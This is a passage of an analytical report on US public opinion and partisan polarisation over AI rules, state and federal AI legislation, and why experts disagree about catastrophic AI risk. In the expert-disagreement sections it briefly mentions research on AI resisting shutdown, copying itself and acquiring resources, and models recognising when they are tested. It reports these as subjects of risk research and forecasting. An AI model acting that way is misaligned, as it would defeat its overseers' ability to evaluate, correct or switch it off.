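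Only one of these polls asked how a safety decision would affect trust. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults on 18 August about a pause in AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each model. Fifty-one percent said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies, but only 18 percent said it would increase it a lot. Even among opponents of a pause, 31 percent said they would trust the companies more. Of those who said a pause would make no difference, 43 percent said they would still distrust AI, and 23 percent said they already trusted it.

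These answers are more hopeful for the labs than the experiments on corporate good deeds, and probably too hopeful. Just Capital, a non-profit that rates companies and sells them advice on what the public expects, did not use a random sample. Respondents were also predicting how they would react to an imaginary pause by an unnamed company, without hearing a rival call it marketing or a president call it a hoax. The Quinnipiac poll, published six weeks later, after OpenAI had paused training for two weeks, found that three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the industry's leaders. There is no earlier answer to the same question for comparison, so the poll cannot show whether the pause earned OpenAI any trust.

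## Does polarisation make agreement on AI rules harder?

Voters can disagree about how worrying AI is and still want similar rules for it. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed Americans from 24 to 28 September 2026, ten days after Trump's "hoax" posts. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Yet about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

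For a legislator, the size of the gap between the parties matters less than whether their majorities disagree. If 76 percent of one party and 54 percent of the other hold a view, it has majority support in both. If the figures were 62 percent and 40 percent, with Republicans at 40 percent, the gap would still be 22 points, but a Republican who voted for an AI slowdown would be defying most of his own voters.

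### What voters of both parties want

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos finished a survey of 1,277 adults on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 percent thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 percent thought the opposite. A majority that large must include many Republicans. Fifty-five percent thought slowing down would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad, which leaves about a third with no opinion. A CBS News poll published two days earlier found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)).

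In October, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, a competitive state, whether the government should do more to regulate AI or leave the companies to regulate themselves. Sixty-one percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats wanted the government to do more.

Earlier surveys found almost no difference between the parties. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, found that three in four members of each party thought AI could eventually threaten human existence (Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 2023). TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a similar result from the same group in 2024. Advocates choose questions that suit them, but Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* also found similar levels of concern in both parties in June 2025. Almost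 a year later, YouGov (2026) found a gap of only five points on whether AI was advancing too quickly.

| Date and opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023: AI could threaten human existence (Axios) | about 75% | about 75% | about 0 |
| June 2024: a careful approach is better than a race (TIME) | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| June 2025: more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 51% | 50% | 1 |
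| May–June 2026: AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| September 2026: AI is developing too fast (Pointer) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| October 2026, Georgia: government should regulate more (Atlanta Journal-Constitution) | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| October 2026, Georgia: no more data centres (Atlanta Journal-Constitution) | 79% | 47% | 32 |

Most of these questions differ too much to form a trend, but the two about speed are nearly the same. In the later poll, Republican concern was 12 points lower and Democratic concern 5 points higher. The summer's AI break-ins should have alarmed both parties, so the drop among Republicans looks like a response to Trump. It may also reflect a difference between the pollsters, which recruit people in different ways. Only 1 percent of YouGov's respondents thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8 percent in the September poll. To tell these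 explanations apart, one pollster would have to repeat its own question.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no ideological divide in what people want from AI rules. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people say which of two invented proposals they prefer. The proposals' features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each one matters. These proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

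Whether a proposal put safety or innovation first had the largest effect on people's choices. They chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56 percent of the time, against 44 percent for those that put innovation first, a difference of 12 percentage points. The other two features, government authority or self-regulation and national or international rules, had effects about a quarter as large. Americans were among the strongest supporters of safety. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety, but being on the left or the right made no difference to how much they cared about it.

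That last result may not carry over to an American debate. The analysis combined seven countries, and "left" means different things in China and the United States, so averaging could have hidden a modest American divide. Respondents also weren't told which politicians were behind the proposals or against them, such as whether Trump opposed one or Sanders had written it.

### How broad support disappears

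People who agree that AI needs rules may disagree about who should write them. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, eight in ten favoured developing AI carefully over racing countries like China. But when asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. A law that gave oversight to any one of these would therefore match the choice of at most 28 percent of the voters polled.

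Respondents in most polls also see no drawback to regulation for themselves. David Byler, head of research at the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights, said in Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) that most people do not work in AI, so they see possible benefits from restricting it and no downside in their own lives. Opponents of a bill try to change this by naming a drawback, such as a lost job at a planned data centre or a military advantage for China. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents seem to have had a similar attitude, since on average they rated even the less popular types of proposal favourably.

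A vote on gun control shows how far support can fall. National polls have regularly found that close to 90 percent of Americans favour background checks on all gun buyers. Yet in 2016, only 48 percent of voters in Maine backed a ballot measure to require checks on most private sales. Opponents had spent months arguing that the measure would turn hunters who lent each other rifles into criminals, and the state's Republican governor had campaigned against it. The polls probably measured what people thought of the idea accurately, but not how they would respond to a specific text with named drawbacks and political opponents.

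The Georgia poll may contain a smaller example. The parties were 21 points apart on regulating AI in general but 32 points apart on data centres, where Republicans had to weigh local nuisance against growth. Most Republicans still supported regulation, while slightly less than half (47 percent) opposed data centres.

### How elite cues work

Few voters have time to study a bill on frontier models. It is easier to find out where trusted politicians stand, so an elite cue can move many people at once. Relying on these cues can be reasonable, as following a doctor's advice is, but it makes public opinion depend on what a few leaders decide to say.

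James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus studied when people follow such cues in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013). They asked Americans about oil drilling and about the DREAM Act, a plan to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. Each participant read one argument for the policy and one against it, and the researchers varied whether each was strong or weak. Some were told nothing about the parties. Others were told which side each party took and that the parties were either close together and internally divided or far apart and united. With a control group for each issue, there were 26 groups.

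The stronger argument usually won when people knew nothing about the parties, or knew the parties' positions but had read that they were not far apart. When people read that the parties were far apart and internally united, they followed their own party, even if it had the weaker argument, and became more confident in their opinions. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), who repeated the experiment on language models in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, note that people's ratings of the arguments split in the same way. Partisans therefore came to think that their party's weaker argument was a good one, rather than knowingly accepting a bad argument out of loyalty. The smallest group had only 44 people, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

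AI in 2026 lay somewhere between the two party conditions. Trump had called the danger a hoax while Bannon demanded a ban on superintelligence, and Democrats were divided too. In the September poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. People who do not know which party is better on AI have less reason to adopt either party's position. If Republicans in Congress united behind Trump's position, Druckman's results suggest that arguments about the risk would lose much of their influence.

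In a 2014 experiment that Pate and colleagues summarise, participants gave their opinion of a 2007 energy law. Telling some of them beforehand that they would have to justify belonging to their party made them agree more with that party. Asking people to justify their opinion of the law instead made no difference compared with a control group.

Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States, and varied who was said to have proposed a COVID-19 policy. Both liberals and conservatives supported a policy more when it was attributed to their own side's politicians than when it was attributed to the other side's. Policies attributed to nonpartisan experts or to a coalition of both sides had wider support, probably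 because people liked and trusted the experts about as much as their own politicians. The United States was not unusually polarised, so rival political groups seem to be enough to produce the effect, without America's particular history.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants bipartisan AI rules, but it may not carry over easily. Flores and colleagues described their experts as nonpartisan. Many of the best-known experts on frontier AI work for the labs or have publicly demanded a law, and experts disagree about the danger. A letter from Geoffrey Hinton may therefore reassure fewer Republicans than one from an epidemiologist whose politics nobody knew.

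Cues from the other party can also push people away from a position. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) investigated why Republicans became more sceptical about climate science after the 1990s. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used software to count cues from each party's politicians in news coverage. Scepticism followed these cues, especially those from Democrats. According to Big Think, a popular science website, supportive cues from Democrats increased first, and Republican scepticism rose afterwards. Changes in opinion did not predict changes in the cues.

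The order of events doesn't establish the cause, because industry campaigns against climate science ran over the same years and many researchers hold them responsible. Merkley and Stecula replied that there is little evidence the campaigns reached the public directly (The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*), although a campaign could work by persuading politicians, who then persuade voters. To test the cause more directly, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans read a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. The results again suggested that political messengers can increase scepticism.

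A Democratic campaign for AI safety rules could therefore reduce Republican support for them, even if no Republican leader commented on them. Sanders cited Coxon's resignation the morning after, and many Democrats campaigned against data centres that autumn. Such campaigns may have won votes, but they may also have led some Republicans to see worrying about AI as a Democratic trait. The timing of the drop in Republican concern is equally consistent with this explanation and with a response to Trump.

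Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly attaches party labels to a rule for frontier models. The March poll in which voters could side with Anthropic or Hegseth is an unplanned and uncontrolled substitute. Its choice between a company and a Republican official is also much more clearly partisan than a question about safety tests.

Party cues may also influence opinions on AI less than opinions on energy laws, because more people expect AI to affect them. Another study in Pate and colleagues' review, on tax cuts and education policy, found that opinions depended on how important the issue was to people as well as on party endorsements. A lorry driver who expects to lose his job to a self-driving lorry has a reason to ignore his party's leader. One driver told the Associated Press that he could picture such lorries running along his motorway day and night.

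### Beliefs about winners and losers

The parties may divide most easily over jobs. A 2026 study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues examined who people think will gain or lose from AI. The preprint, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, describes a survey that asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them.

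The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people who answer many questions in a similar way. They found four groups (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). One group expected AI to help workers and lower prices. A significant part of the public saw it as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. People who saw a threat preferred policies that delay job losses, such as limits on automation, while optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining.

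These beliefs already matched people's party preferences, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit them. The warning is reasonable, but a match at one moment does not show that parties created the beliefs. People who distrust large companies may have been more likely to join one party before they heard of ChatGPT. The survey was also about economic effects, and voters who disagree about retraining can still agree that labs should test their models for biological weapons risks. Congress may endanger safety rules by putting both subjects into one bill, as Biden put civil rights and model testing into one order.

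Elected officials may also see AI differently from the people they represent. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and finds systematic differences in how the two groups expect AI to affect firms, consumers and workers. Similarly, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did. Agreement among voters therefore doesn't guarantee agreement in a legislature.

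### The 99–1 vote

The largest show of unity on AI in Congress came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove an AI clause from Trump's main budget bill. The clause, which the House had narrowly passed as part of the bill, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, led the effort to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted to keep it.

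The vote count makes senators look more united than they were. Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, also voted to remove it. He and Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' control of their own voices and likenesses, but she withdrew her support the day before the vote. Once the clause was certain to lose, its supporters had little reason to defend it on the record. The budget procedure required only a simple majority, so with 53 seats and the vice president's casting vote, Republicans could keep the clause if three of their senators opposed it, but not if four did.

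Those Republicans' reasons had little to do with frontier models. Tennessee had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations, and Blackburn did not want Congress to override it. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to losing their states' powers, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the plan. Big technology companies had lobbied for the plan. The vote is therefore good evidence that federal–state conflict can divide a party from its leaders and that industry lobbying can fail. It is weaker evidence of agreement on AI safety, because senators only had to agree that states could keep making rules, without choosing any themselves.

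Republicans in the House tried again that autumn but failed to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. His executive order could not repeal state laws, but it gave Republicans a much clearer signal of his position than they had in July, when he had not campaigned publicly for the moratorium.

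### State laws

States have passed far more AI measures than Congress. In 2024, 31 states adopted AI laws or resolutions, according to Mountain Media News. Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office in California, New York and Illinois, so a law there may need no Republican votes, even though these states are often cited as proof that legislators can agree on AI.

New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, is the best evidence of agreement between the parties. In June 2025 it passed the State Senate by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 of the 63 Senate seats, so at least 17 Republicans must have voted for it. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, then insisted on changes that brought the bill closer to California's disclosure law and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. She signed it about a week after Trump's order against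 state AI laws.

California's experience points the same way, since a Democratic legislature passed SB 1047 and a Democratic governor vetoed it. Disagreement between the parties cannot explain why strict bills fail where one party controls both the legislature and the governorship. Both governors' states also had large technology or finance industries that did not want the bills. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, but the frontier labs had less at stake in that subject.

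Republican states followed a similar path. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione first proposed broad duties for companies that use AI in important decisions. After businesses objected, he replaced that proposal with a much narrower bill, mostly about government use and deliberate harm, which Abbott signed in June 2025. Partisan pressure is easier to see in Utah. In February 2026 the White House told legislators there that it opposed a transparency bill for frontier developers written by a Republican, Doug Fiefia. Trump's advisers were trying to persuade members of their own party who did not yet agree with them.

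### Congress to December 2026

Polarisation has not stopped Congress from passing at least one law that covers AI. The Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Senate passed it without objection, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. None of the usual opponents objected to it, and large technology companies supported it. The president's wife also campaigned for it, and the victims were easy to sympathise with.

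By contrast, Congress had passed no legislation on frontier models by the end of November 2026, although members of both parties had made joint proposals. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal testing programme in September 2025, and Obernolte and Trahan's draft followed in June 2026. The Straits Times noted in September that there was little chance of quick action after the summer's incidents because the House was in recess until after the midterms.

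Ordinary inaction explains a good part of this. Congress enacts fewer than 2 percent of the bills its members introduce, so the failure of any one bill needs no special explanation. Online privacy has never divided the parties sharply, and in 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. But the full House never voted on it, partly because Pelosi and other Californians objected that it would override their state's stronger law. AI bills face the same dispute over state laws. Many Republicans and most of the industry want a national rule that replaces state laws, while many Democrats want one that leaves states free to do more. Some Republicans, such as Blackburn, have also defended their own states' laws.

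Rivalry with China has had a more mixed effect. Trump uses it to argue against slowing down, and Republicans in the September poll were more likely than Democrats to call competition with China important. But it has also united the parties on keeping AI technology from China. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 73 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats wanted to ban exports of powerful models to potential adversaries. The rivalry seems to affect which AI rules Congress will consider more than whether it will consider any.

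Lobbying cannot fully explain the deadlock either, because by September 2026 some of the richest companies lobbying on AI wanted a law. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules and Anthropic was circulating its own bill, while other companies and investors spent heavily to keep federal rules light. Hesitant legislators can point to this disagreement to justify waiting.

Partisanship still matters, mainly through party leaders. Republicans control the presidency and both chambers until January 2027. Democrats can therefore use the Senate's 60-vote rule to block a law that overrides the states, but they cannot stop Republican leaders from bringing a testing bill to a vote. Those leaders had little reason to embarrass President Trump, who had called the danger a hoax. The deadlock of 2026 therefore came less from hostility between Democratic and Republican voters than from Trump's influence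 over his own party.

After the midterms, Democrats will lead both chambers and can bring up any bill they like. With 54 Senate seats and two races uncalled the day after the election, they would need four to six Republicans to reach 60 votes. If Trump kept his promise to veto the bill, they would need 11 to 13 Republican senators and two-thirds of the House to override him. Four Republicans were enough to defeat the moratorium in 2025, when voting against it meant defending their own states. Overriding a veto would mean siding with a Democratic Congress against a Republican president, which is much closer to the situation in which Druckman's participants were no longer persuaded by the better argument.

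## Why do AI experts disagree, and does politics play a part?

Experts agree on much of what AI systems have already done, but their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Even so, people with very different estimates sometimes want the same rules.

It is also unclear who counts as an expert. People who train models know how the models work but have no special skill at predicting their effects on society, and some of the best forecasters have never trained a model.

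### What has already happened

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to a shared statement of the facts. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it after the 2023 summit, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. More than 30 people wrote it. A panel of advisers nominated by over 30 governments and international organisations commented on a draft, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the writers had the final say. The nominating governments include China but not the United States.

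Climate scientists work under tighter political control than AI experts do. Governments approve, line by line, the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. This process is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes the findings hard for governments to disown later. No government has committed itself to findings on AI in this way.

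Under the rules described on the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the report's writers should try to reach consensus and explain where and why experts disagree, and they may record the views of those who still object. In the interim edition of May 2024, Ireland's nominee objected that the report's language made humanity's prospects look bleak whatever policymakers did.

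Bengio signed both of the 2023 statements on AI risk, so a critic could suspect him of steering the report's conclusions. But its contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. The report also makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes tests before release less reliable. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically. Almost every expert can accept that statement because it doesn't settle their main disagreement.

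Experts can also accept the same facts but disagree about what those facts mean. In July 2025 CSET held a workshop on the growing use of AI in AI research. Some observers see this trend as a sign that AI will soon do all the research, while others see it as an ordinary extension of the software tools programmers have always used.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher, depending on how the question was worded.

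The same survey asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over most research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53 percent of respondents thought this at least as likely as not. The institute campaigns for slower AI development and chose a figure that suits its case. But together with the 5 percent median, the figure suggests that many researchers expect very fast progress without expecting it to end in disaster.

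Experts' forecasts changed greatly with small changes in the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform humans at every task, the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047. When it asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116. The questions are so similar in meaning that a 69-year gap is hard to justify. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and those who had thought most about the subject may have been the most likely to reply.

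Part of the disagreement over probabilities may come from how people express ignorance. CSET gives the example of a die that is known to have a star on one face and none on two others, while the remaining three might have one. Someone asked how confident they are that a star will come up could say one in six, because they are sure of only one star. Asked whether a star could come up, they could say four in six, because four faces might have one. Two AI experts with identical evidence could likewise give 17 percent and 67 percent, because one is reporting what the evidence establishes and the other what it leaves possible.

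In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a standing panel to track the forecasts of experts, including highly cited computer scientists, AI industry workers, economists and policy specialists. In the first results, published that November, panel members gave on average a 23 percent chance that AI would progress very rapidly by 2030 and a 28 percent chance that progress would be slow. The median expert expected less progress than the heads of the frontier labs did. The forecasts predate the models and break-ins of 2026, so some members may have changed their minds.

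### What should governments do?

Agreement on policy grew more visible in the summer of 2026. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of rival labs published on 28 July. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

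Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, find three separate claims in the employees' statement:

1. The frontier labs are close to fully automating AI research and development.
2. This automation would bring serious risks.
3. Building the ability to slow it down is a good way to deal with those risks.

Someone could reject the first claim and still support the third, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Someone else could accept the first two and reject the third because they fear how a government might use such a power. The modest request probably helped the statement attract signatures, which had passed 1,300 by early August. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that the statement showed "strong consensus". It does show that many people at competing companies agree, but a petition does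 not record how many people read it and declined to sign.

On 28 September, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 20 others published a paper on automated AI research through a programme on AI science and policy at the University of Cambridge, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*. They asked for state control before a possible "intelligence explosion". The signatories included Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The last three signed in a personal capacity (InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026)).

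The group thinks that within two years AI could do most of the complex research projects that now take months. Because a lab can run many copies of a model at once, full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models. The group also says that an intelligence explosion might not happen, because computer hardware could run short, some parts of research could be hard to automate, and each new discovery could take more effort than the last.

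They want governments to place auditors inside the labs and require the labs to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast they are progressing and where AI makes important research decisions. They also want limits on how quickly a lab may make its models more capable, the power to stop dangerous experiments, and emergency plans.

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio in 2018 and thinks fears of extinction are misplaced, did not take part in the paper, as HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes. Its 22 contributors chose to write together, so the paper shows that the concern reaches senior figures at several labs, but not how common it is in the field. Bengio also leads a report that takes no position on policy while signing papers that do, so people who dislike the papers may stop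 trusting the report.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from the labs, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees were divided over red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a system crossed them. One forecaster said that the more precisely you define such a limit, the less it has to do with the danger you are worried about. Others doubted that anyone could enforce it.

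Almost all of the 25 were in favour of measures to make the labs' work more transparent. One reason is that people who disagree about the danger can all expect better information to support their case. Auditors and mandatory reporting, the least disputed proposals in the September paper, therefore reflect what experts agree on better than its proposed speed limits do.

### Eight weeks of argument

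In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe only because they have not listened to each other. It used an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people on opposite sides of a question investigate it together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on the project, in which 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31.

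They were forecasting an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
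| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

After eight weeks, the worried group's estimate had fallen slightly but was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates, though for some of them the debate had little to do with it. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

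Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass humans at most cognitive work this century. They disagreed mainly about how soon it would do so, whether it would develop goals that led it to kill people, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. The sceptics' estimate of the risk of severe harm over a thousand years was close to the worried group's, but the sceptics spread that risk over many centuries, while the worried group expected most of it before 2100.

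These forecasts reflected different views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the fact that many large animals died out soon after humans reached new continents, and expected a more intelligent species to be as dangerous to us. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Like the spectators' assumptions about who was playing white in the chess example, these starting points lead people to read the same evidence differently.

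Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. They illustrate the strength of a good crux with a sceptic who thinks the risk is 1 percent. A yes, which has a one in five chance, would move the sceptic to about 3.4 percent, and a no to about 0.4 percent. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was likely to narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

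The break-ins of 2026 are the kind of real-world demonstration the sceptics had asked for, although the crux concerned self-copying and resistance to shutdown rather than hacking. Some sceptics may therefore have raised their estimates since 2023. Another informative crux for each group was whether its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think it was informative mostly because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but they do not rule out that people simply defer to their colleagues.

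The results do not show how AI experts in general would respond to a debate. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and only two were AI specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in the effective altruism community suggested the worried participants. A debate between sceptical and worried machine-learning researchers might have gone differently. But failure to agree is common in projects of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in them, and only about 34 percent clearly reported that anyone had changed their beliefs.

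The debate also showed that people with different forecasts can support similar rules. One sceptic wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another participant thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance that AI would kill most of humanity as to a 25 percent chance. Someone who puts the chance at 0.12 percent may disagree, but a probability far below a worried expert's estimate can still justify testing and audits.

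### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

Many AI researchers have spent less than 80 hours studying the case for catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The least worried participants were also the least familiar with such ideas.

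Respondents' opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people could control, thought the risks were overstated and believed people could always switch off a misbehaving system. The other expected advanced AI to act as an agent with its own drive to survive. Safety researchers' average agreement that people could always switch AI off was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 for academics.

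The link between unfamiliarity and scepticism could run in either direction. Unfamiliarity may cause scepticism, which would be convenient for safety researchers because they could then win people over by explaining their ideas, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could cite the survey to call them ignorant too. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and at most about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme with which Field was affiliated. The adversarial collaboration is better evidence on whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism, because its sceptics learned the arguments thoroughly and barely changed their minds.

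Although 43 percent of Field's respondents thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them.

### Ideology among experts

Research in other fields shows that expertise doesn't remove political bias. For *Who Said or What Said?* (2023), Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to judge statements by prominent economists, and secretly varied the name attached to each. Across the experiment, economists agreed less when a less mainstream name replaced a mainstream one, although 82 percent had said that people should judge a statement only by its content. For example, they agreed 6.6 percent less with a criticism of patents and copyright when it carried the name of the Marxist economist Richard Wolff instead of its real author, David Levine.

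A reader can reasonably give more weight to a better-qualified author, so an effect of the name does not by itself prove bias. But if that explained the effect, specialists in the relevant subject should have relied less on names than other economists did, and Javdani and Chang found no such difference. The size of the effect also varied with the economists' political views. Removing the name altogether reduced agreement too, which suggests that deference to authority mattered as well as ideology.

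In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (2024), George Borjas and Nate Breznau analysed an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had first stated their own views on immigration. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. Their results differed mainly because they chose different statistical models. Other participants gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

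Ideology probably explained only a small part of the variation. When Breznau and a larger group first analysed the same experiment in 2022, they found that researchers' expertise and prior beliefs accounted for very little of the variation. AI forecasters' values can influence their answers even more than the immigration researchers' values could, because no shared set of data can settle the chance of extinction.

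Comparable evidence on AI experts is scarce. The surveys by AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and Field mostly compare people by occupation, knowledge or forecasting record, and those comparisons cannot show whether Republican and Democratic experts differ. The closest study of party differences, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), covers American politicians and officials. In its surveys from 2022 and 2023, Republican local policymakers were less supportive than Democrats of regulating AI in general, requiring AI systems to be safe, robust and fair, and checking hiring software for bias. These differences existed before Trump called the danger a hoax. But the questions were about policy, and politicians who disagree about regulation may still agree about what a model can do.

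A researcher could repeat Javdani and Chang's experiment with AI experts, attributing the same statement about AI to Hinton, LeCun, Amodei or Sacks. Until someone does, it is reasonable to assume that AI experts are no less prone to political bias than economists, but there is little basis for saying how much of their disagreement that bias explains.

### Who pays AI researchers?

Financial interests are easier to document than political ones. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) examined computer scientists at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding it could trace had received money from large technology companies. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) reported that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. A professor who depends on a company's grants, or hopes her students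 will work there, has a reason not to offend it.

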